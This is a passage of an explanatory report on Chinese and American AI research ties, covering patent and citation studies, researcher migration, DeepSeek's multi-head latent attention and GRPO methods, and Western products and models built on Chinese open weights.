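Comparing the topics researchers work on is another way to look for dependence. In *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?*, Min, Zhao and colleagues (2023) collected 712,878 AI papers from 2000 to 2019. They listed the keywords in papers written entirely in China and in papers written entirely in the United States, and measured the overlap by dividing the number of shared keywords by the total number on both lists. They then looked for the time lag at which the two lists matched best. American papers from 2000 to 2009 best matched Chinese papers published 5.6 years later on average. The lag was five years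 for American papers from 2010, one year for 2015, and zero for 2018.

The lag of zero for 2018 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the data stop in 2019 and a lag of more than one year could not have shown up. The figure for 2015 is better evidence, since a lag of up to four years would have been visible. Matching keywords can't prove imitation, as both countries may have been following the same discoveries. Still, the long lag before 2010 is what one would expect if Chinese researchers were following an American lead, and it fits Liang Wenfeng's description of the past. Most of that lag had disappeared by the mid-2010s.

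### Patents and the drift between two hubs

Companies that publish few papers may still apply for patents, and a patent has to cite earlier inventions. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, trained a language model to recognise AI patents. It identified 876,668 among American patents granted from 1976 to 2023 and 651,630 among Chinese patents granted from 2010 to 2023. On test data, 97 per cent of the patents it labelled as AI were correctly labelled, and it found 91 per cent of the AI patents.

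To measure how much Chinese inventors draw on American patents, Fang and colleagues used a double correction:

p = (citations to US patents / number of US patents) / (citations to Chinese patents / number of Chinese patents)

A score of p = 1 means a Chinese inventor is as likely to cite any given American patent as any given Chinese one. In the hypothetical example above, B's score for citing A would be 0.75/1.5 = 0.5. Fang and colleagues calculated the score for each year, separately for AI patents and other patents, and did the same for American patents citing Chinese ones.

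Chinese AI patents cite American patents more intensively than Chinese patents in other fields do, while American AI patents cite Chinese patents less intensively than other American patents do. The imbalance is greatest in algorithms and data-intensive fields and smaller in hardware. This is some of the better evidence that Chinese dependence on the US is specific to AI, because comparing AI patents with other patents accounts for any general habit of citing American inventions.

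The patent evidence has weaknesses too. The study counts a patent as American if the US patent office granted it. The leading owners of these patents include Samsung, Canon and Sony, so a citation to one may credit a Korean or Japanese invention. Patent examiners also add citations, sometimes to patents the inventor never read. Because an application can take years to be granted, patents issued by 2023 cover little of the work on today's language models.

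Fang and colleagues also found that researchers in the two countries had cited each other more intensively since about 2005. This appears to contradict *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026), which concluded that the countries have been moving apart. Gallo and colleagues built yearly networks of joint papers and citations between countries, using nearly 2 million AI papers from 1990 to 2021 and later papers that cite them. They estimated how strong each link should be from each country's totals. American–Chinese joint papers and citations grew between 2000 and 2021, but fell further and further behind these estimates.

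Both results can be true because the studies measure different things. Fang and colleagues compare foreign citations with domestic ones. Gallo and colleagues test whether China and the United States exchange as much with each other as their links with all countries would predict. If Chinese researchers cite more American papers each year, but their citations of British, Indian and Singaporean papers grow even faster, the first measure can rise while the second falls.

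Gallo and colleagues also report the gap as a z-score, which is the difference between observed and expected values divided by the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. The same percentage gap gives a z-score further from zero in a larger sample. In a hypothetical case where one expects 100 joint papers, give or take 10, and finds 90, the score is −1. If one expects 10,000, give or take 100, and finds 9,000, the score is −10, though the shortfall is 10 per cent in both cases. Growth in the number of papers is probably not the whole explanation for the divergence, because it became stronger when Gallo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a correction for the model's variance. Their measure also adds together citations in both directions, so it cannot show which country depends more on the other.

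### Joint papers

Researchers in China and the United States wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade, more than any other pair of countries, according to Georgetown University figures in The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). This raw count is misleading because the two countries publish more AI research than any others. They would top the list even if they were somewhat reluctant to work together, as Gallo and colleagues find they are.

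WIRED analysed the papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2025 and found that 141 of 5,290, or 2.7 per cent, had authors from both American and Chinese institutions. In 2024 there were slightly fewer joint papers, 134 of 4,497, but they made up a larger share, 3.0 per cent. In March 2026 the conference's organisers caused an uproar among AI researchers by announcing that they would not review or publish papers from institutions under American sanctions (The Wire China, 2026).

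WIRED also counted the models that researchers used. Meta's Llama was a key element of 106 papers from Chinese institutions, and Alibaba's Qwen featured in 63 papers with American authors. The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026) also covered this analysis. These counts, too, need adjusting for the number of researchers in each country. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026) found that 41 per cent of the researchers sampled from the same conference worked in China and 34 per cent in the United States. After that adjustment, Chinese researchers used Llama about 1.4 times as much as American researchers used Qwen, down from 1.7 times on the raw counts, which is a fairly even exchange. However, researchers often pick an open-weight model simply as something to experiment on, so a mention in a paper does not show that they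 learned anything from it.

Do joint papers benefit one side more than the other? In *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, AlShebli, Memon and colleagues examined more than 5 million AI papers by over 350,000 scientists between 2000 and 2021. They assigned each paper to the country of its last author, usually the head of the lab. They then matched joint papers with others that had the same publication year, team size and last author's institution, and compared citations over the first two years.

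Chinese-led papers with American co-authors received more citations than matched papers without them throughout the period. For American-led papers, Chinese co-authors made no difference in the first decade but brought a significant gain in the last five years. American-led papers had the most impact with Chinese partners, whereas Chinese-led papers had more impact with partners in India, South Korea, Australia, Britain and Canada than with Americans. AlShebli and colleagues suggest that the United States might therefore lose more than China if collaboration stopped, though they call for further research.

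Joint papers may get more citations because the authors have colleagues in two countries who notice and cite them, rather than because the research is better. AlShebli and colleagues saw the same broad trends when they excluded citations from the lead author's own country, but this still counts citations from the co-author's country, where the additional readers are. Joint papers also got into five top conferences at a higher rate. Reviewers there do not see authors' names, so a wider circle of colleagues is a less likely explanation, but the teams may still have been stronger to begin with.

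### Where the researchers went

Researchers who move take with them knowledge that never appears in a paper, such as which experiments failed. AlShebli and colleagues found that most AI scientists who moved to China came from the United States, and that most who moved to the United States came from China. Scientists who had moved from the United States to China also kept up their old contacts, writing 54 per cent of their later papers with US-based co-authors, compared with less than 3 per cent for similar scientists in China who had not made the move.

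In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) used a small group to examine a worry sometimes raised by critics of Chinese AI, that America trains researchers who then go home and compete with it. From a random sample of NeurIPS 2019 papers, they took the 100 authors who had a first degree from a Chinese university and were then studying or working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

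The ten who went back to China can still matter a great deal. Two founded start-ups, including Yang Zhilin, who started Moonshot AI after a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. Two took senior posts at large technology companies, and five became professors at leading universities. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 now work for American companies. By headcount, the United States gained far more from this group than China did, even though Chinese universities had paid for their first degrees.

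Sheehan and Zhuang tracked only researchers who were already at American institutions, but they saw signs that more of China's top researchers were choosing to stay in China. In Carnegie's 2026 survey of more than 10,000 NeurIPS 2025 authors, 69 per cent of those with a Chinese first degree worked in China, up from 57 per cent in 2022. The United States still attracts many more researchers than it loses, but a Chinese lab can now recruit most of its staff from people who have stayed in China.

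DeepSeek hired many of its researchers from within China. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of the 223 researchers who wrote the company's first five major papers. Only 24 per cent had any American ties, and 63 per cent of those had spent just one year in the United States. A June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution added two papers, including the one on DeepSeek's V4 model, which brought the total to 356 researchers. Of the 271 whose affiliations are known, 145, or 53.5 per cent, had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions.

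DeepSeek still benefits to some extent from American training. The 80 authors who had ever held an American affiliation were the most accomplished group, averaging 4,108 citations each, and most of them now work in China. But researchers' careers make it hard to argue that DeepSeek owes its success mainly to people taught at American universities. Of the 31 researchers who contributed to all seven papers in the updated study, ten have worked only in China. These careers are evidence about training rather than ideas, because a researcher who has never left Hangzhou can read Google's papers as easily as one in California.

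## DeepSeek's methods and Chinese open models in Western AI

Developers outside China can also read DeepSeek's papers, and they have adopted two methods it published in 2024. Multi-head latent attention (MLA) reduces the memory a model needs to generate text, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) reduces the computing needed to train a model by trial and error. Both build on American methods, so they also give some idea of how much a Chinese lab has added to the research it read.

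### Multi-head latent attention

To generate each new token, a model needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens. These don't change as the text grows, so the model stores them instead of recomputing them at each step. Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025) point out in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* that this store can become a bottleneck when the text is long.

DeepSeek introduced MLA in its V2 model in May 2024. V2 has 128 attention heads, each with keys and values of 128 numbers, according to the specification in *Mechanistic Critics for Sample-Efficient NPU Design-Space Exploration* (2026). With ordinary attention, V2 would have to store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token per layer.

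Google's two methods of sharing keys and values between heads would shrink this store. Multi-query attention uses a single set for all heads, so V2 would keep 2 × 128 = 256 numbers. Grouped-query attention uses several sets, and with eight, as in Yi-34B, V2 would keep 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048. Sharing tends to reduce accuracy somewhat, since heads with the same keys and values are less able to pick out different things.

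MLA gives every head its own keys and values but stores them in compressed form. In V2 a token reaches the attention step as a list h of 5,120 numbers. Ordinary attention would compute all 32,768 keys and values from that list, so they contain a lot of redundancy. MLA first shrinks h to a vector c of 512 numbers and then computes the keys k and values v from c. In simplified notation, the formulas in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) are:

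c = W₁h

k = W₂c

v = W₃c

Training sets the three matrices, so the model learns which 512 numbers are worth keeping. Only c goes into the store.

In practice, the model can skip rebuilding the keys. A head scores an earlier token by taking the dot product of its query q and that token's key W₂c, which equals (W₂ᵀq) · c. The head can therefore transform its query once and compare the result directly with the stored vectors. Rotary position embeddings prevent this because they rotate each key by an angle that depends on its position, so no single transformed query works for all the earlier tokens. DeepSeek solved this by encoding word order in a separate rotated key of 64 numbers, which all heads share, much as in multi-query attention.

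MLA stores 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per token per layer, about 1/57 of the 32,768 that ordinary attention would store. DeepSeek-V3 has the same attention dimensions and 61 layers. For a text of 128,000 tokens, the longest it handles, MLA stores about 4.5 billion numbers, compared with about 256 billion for ordinary attention.

Multi-query attention would store even less, so the case for MLA also depends on quality. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka reports that in DeepSeek's own comparisons, grouped-query attention did worse than ordinary attention, while MLA did slightly better. Wang and Kantarcioglu find MLA's gain surprising, because compression can only lose information. They suspect that the separate position key explains it, but DeepSeek has not reported an experiment that isolates the key's effect. Raschka has also heard from colleagues that in models with fewer than about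 100 billion weights, grouped-query attention works better than MLA or is at least easier to get right.

### Group relative policy optimization

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a question, a program scores the answer, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Instead of the raw score, developers use the advantage, which is how much better an answer scored than expected, because a right answer to a very easy question is no reason to change the weights. OpenAI's proximal policy optimization (PPO), from 2017, estimates the expected score with a second network called the value model.

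*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, gives two reasons for dropping the value model. It is typically about as large as the language model itself, which adds a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train, since it has to predict the score at every token although the reward usually arrives only at the last one. GRPO instead has the model answer the same question several times and compares each reward r with the average for the group:

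Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If only the first answer is right, the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 0.43. The right answer then gets +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58 each, so a rare success has a stronger effect on the weights. If all four answers are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the comparison provides no training signal.

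GRPO keeps most of the rest of PPO. For each token in an answer, it computes the ratio ρ between the token's probability under the updated model and its probability under the model that wrote the answer. Training then maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where "clip" holds ρ within a narrow band around 1. Once an update has made a good token more likely by a factor of 1 + ε, pushing further brings no benefit, so a single batch of answers cannot pull the model far off course. GRPO also keeps the usual penalty for drifting away from a reference model, though it moves the penalty from the reward to the training objective. It is best described as a simplification of an American algorithm.

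DeepSeek first tried GRPO on a model with 7 billion weights, using about 144,000 mathematics questions with 64 answers to each. Accuracy rose from 82.9 to 88.2 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school problems, and from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent on the harder MATH. It also rose from 84.6 to 88.8 per cent on a Chinese test, although the training questions came from English material.

### DeepSeek-R1 as a test of the free-riding claim

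In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek had first trained a version called R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to the V3 base model. It gave R1-Zero no worked solutions to imitate and rewarded it for correct final answers in the right format. DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from about 16 per cent to over 70 per cent. DeepSeek trained R1 itself by alternating reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on examples, and R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1.

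R1 did not get its abilities from American weights, since DeepSeek trained its base model, V3, from random ones. DeepSeek also could not have read how to build o1. OpenAI had said that it used reinforcement learning to teach o1 to reason, but it had not published the training method, and it hid the model's reasoning from users. DeepSeek had published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI previewed o1. The weak form of the free-riding claim still holds, because GRPO was derived from PPO. DeepSeek may also have benefited from seeing o1 succeed, since o1's success showed that reinforcement learning on reasoning problems was worth a lot of computing power.

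The accusation of distillation is harder to settle. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning required only a way to check answers, but its base model could already have learned from text written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later acknowledged that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI models, but denied including such material on purpose. Outsiders also cannot inspect all the examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1.

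In 2025, the French company Mistral trained Magistral Medium with a modified GRPO and no reasoning examples from other models, and reported a gain of nearly 50 percentage points on AIME. This is some evidence that a large gain is possible without copying a stronger model's reasoning. It makes DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero more plausible, but doesn't rule out that distillation also helped R1.

### Which Western models use these methods

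Mistral is also the clearest Western user of MLA. Raschka lists Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, among the models that use it, and its published dimensions are very close to DeepSeek-V3's. The Mistral dimensions below come from ApX, a third-party catalogue that mislabels the attention method as "Multi-Layer Attention", so they may not be fully reliable. The total number of weights comes from Mistral (2025).

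| | DeepSeek-V3 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 61 | 61 |
| Numbers per token (width) | 7,168 | 7,168 |
| Attention heads | 128 | 128 |
| Compressed vector | 512 | 512 |
| Experts the router can choose from | 256 | 128 |
| Experts chosen per token | 8 | 4 |
| Inner width of each expert | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| Total weights | 671 billion | 675 billion |

Mistral appears to have halved the number of experts in DeepSeek-V3's design and doubled their size. Red Hat's *About Mistral 3 large language models* also describes a DeepSeek-V3-style design with fewer, larger experts. The resemblance is at least as close as the one between Yi and LLaMA, and in both cases it is in the design, not the weights.

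Mistral tells users to run its 2026 model, Mistral Small 4, with software written for MLA. Nvidia's documentation page *nemo_automodel.components.models.mistral4.model* describes the model's attention as MLA with a scaling method from Meta's Llama 4.

American developers who publish their designs have been slower to adopt MLA. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2)'s Olmo 3 use other kinds of attention. Arcee chose grouped-query attention for its 400-billion-weight model, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). Arcee had little time or computing power to spare and prioritized stable training, which may have counted against MLA because it is harder to implement. The Indian company Sarvam used grouped-query attention in a model with 30 billion weights and MLA in one with 105 billion, which fits Raschka's view that MLA is worth using at larger sizes.

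Some developers have borrowed other parts of DeepSeek's design. In July 2026, Thinking Machines, an American company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released an open-weight model called Inkling. It follows DeepSeek-V3's mixture-of-experts layout, according to *Thinking Machine Lab’s Inkling Model Targets Trust and Flexibility in Open-Source AI* (Weijin Research, 2026), but it does not use MLA. Raschka describes a mixture of local and global attention, with a learned position bias instead of rotary embeddings.

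GRPO is more widely used. Besides Mistral, Nvidia used it for its Llama-Nemotron Ultra model, and Ai2 used a modified version for Olmo 3. Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool, also modified GRPO. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), it stopped dividing each answer's contribution by the answer's length, which had introduced a bias, and stopped dividing by the standard deviation.

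Dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate small differences between answers. If three answers earn 1 and the fourth earns 0, the fourth gets an advantage of −1.73. If the fourth earns 0.99, perhaps because of a trivial difference in style, the standard deviation shrinks along with the gap and the advantage is still −1.73. Cursor found that this gave far too much weight to small differences between equally correct answers. GRPO has spread partly as a starting point that each developer alters.

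Nobody can do the same count for the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because these companies rarely disclose how they build them. DeepSeek published its methods first, but these companies may have adopted them or may have found something similar earlier and kept it secret.

### American products built on Chinese weights

Cursor took a base model from China as well as a training method. It chose Kimi K2.5, a Moonshot model with 1.04 trillion weights, after comparing several base models on programming knowledge and on how well they predicted Cursor's own code. It then trained Kimi further on a large body of text, mostly code, before applying reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. The resulting model, Composer 2, scored 61.7 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line.

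Cursor did not mention Kimi in its launch announcement. A developer found the name in an identifier that Cursor's servers sent back, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. A Cursor co-founder acknowledged the omission, and Moonshot said that a commercial partnership authorised the use. The complaint about missing credit was much like the one against 01.AI, except that Cursor had used another company's weights. A Cursor vice president said that about a quarter of the computation behind the final model had gone into the Kimi base, which does not mean that a quarter of Composer's ability came from Moonshot.

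Harvey, an American legal software company, built its Tenet model on Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*, OpenAI is one of Harvey's backers, and Harvey intends Tenet to displace OpenAI's models in its product. Harvey trained Tenet on about 1,750 simulated legal tasks using GSPO, a method from Alibaba's Qwen team that is related to GRPO, and used another Kimi model to grade the answers. Tenet completed almost twice as many held-out tasks as the original K3. If K3 was distilled from an American model, as American officials suspect, some of what Harvey gained from Moonshot originally came from that American model.

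Thinking Machines trained Inkling from scratch but used data generated by open models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Weijin Research says the company used this data for a first round of fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning. This is also distillation, though Moonshot makes Kimi K2.5 freely available.

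Chinese weights saved Cursor and Harvey a great deal of training, but the companies probably would not have been stuck for long without them. Harvey saw similar improvements when it worked with other models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. A newer European alternative is Mistral Large 4, which Mistral opened in October 2026. Mistral says that it trained the model from scratch and that the model scores 19.7 per cent on a demanding coding test, against 17.3 per cent for Kimi K3.

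### Downloads and derivatives

A few well-known products may not be typical. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models, mainly on Hugging Face. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had reached 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models. The Chinese share of new derivatives, which are models that developers adapt from an existing one, rose from 10 per cent in November 2023 to 70 per cent in February 2026.

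Alibaba's Qwen models account for most of this, with 942 million of the Chinese downloads and 69 per cent of all new derivatives. About three quarters of the downloads are of models with fewer than 10 billion weights. Someone who fine-tunes a small Qwen model on a single graphics card adds to these totals, but is doing something very different from Cursor.

The download figures also don't measure how much the West uses Chinese models. Lambert and Brand assign each download to the model developer's country, not the user's, so the total includes Qwen downloads by Chinese users. Automated programs that download the same file repeatedly inflate the numbers, and a company that downloads a model once and serves it to millions of customers adds only one download.

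Lambert and Brand checked the trend against OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. Among the most-used open models there, the Chinese share of tokens grew from 2.8 per cent to over 70 per cent in 14 months. They also compared downloads with what is normal for a model's size and age. On that measure, though, two large American models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, reached roughly 17 to 20 times the norm, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 fell well short of it.
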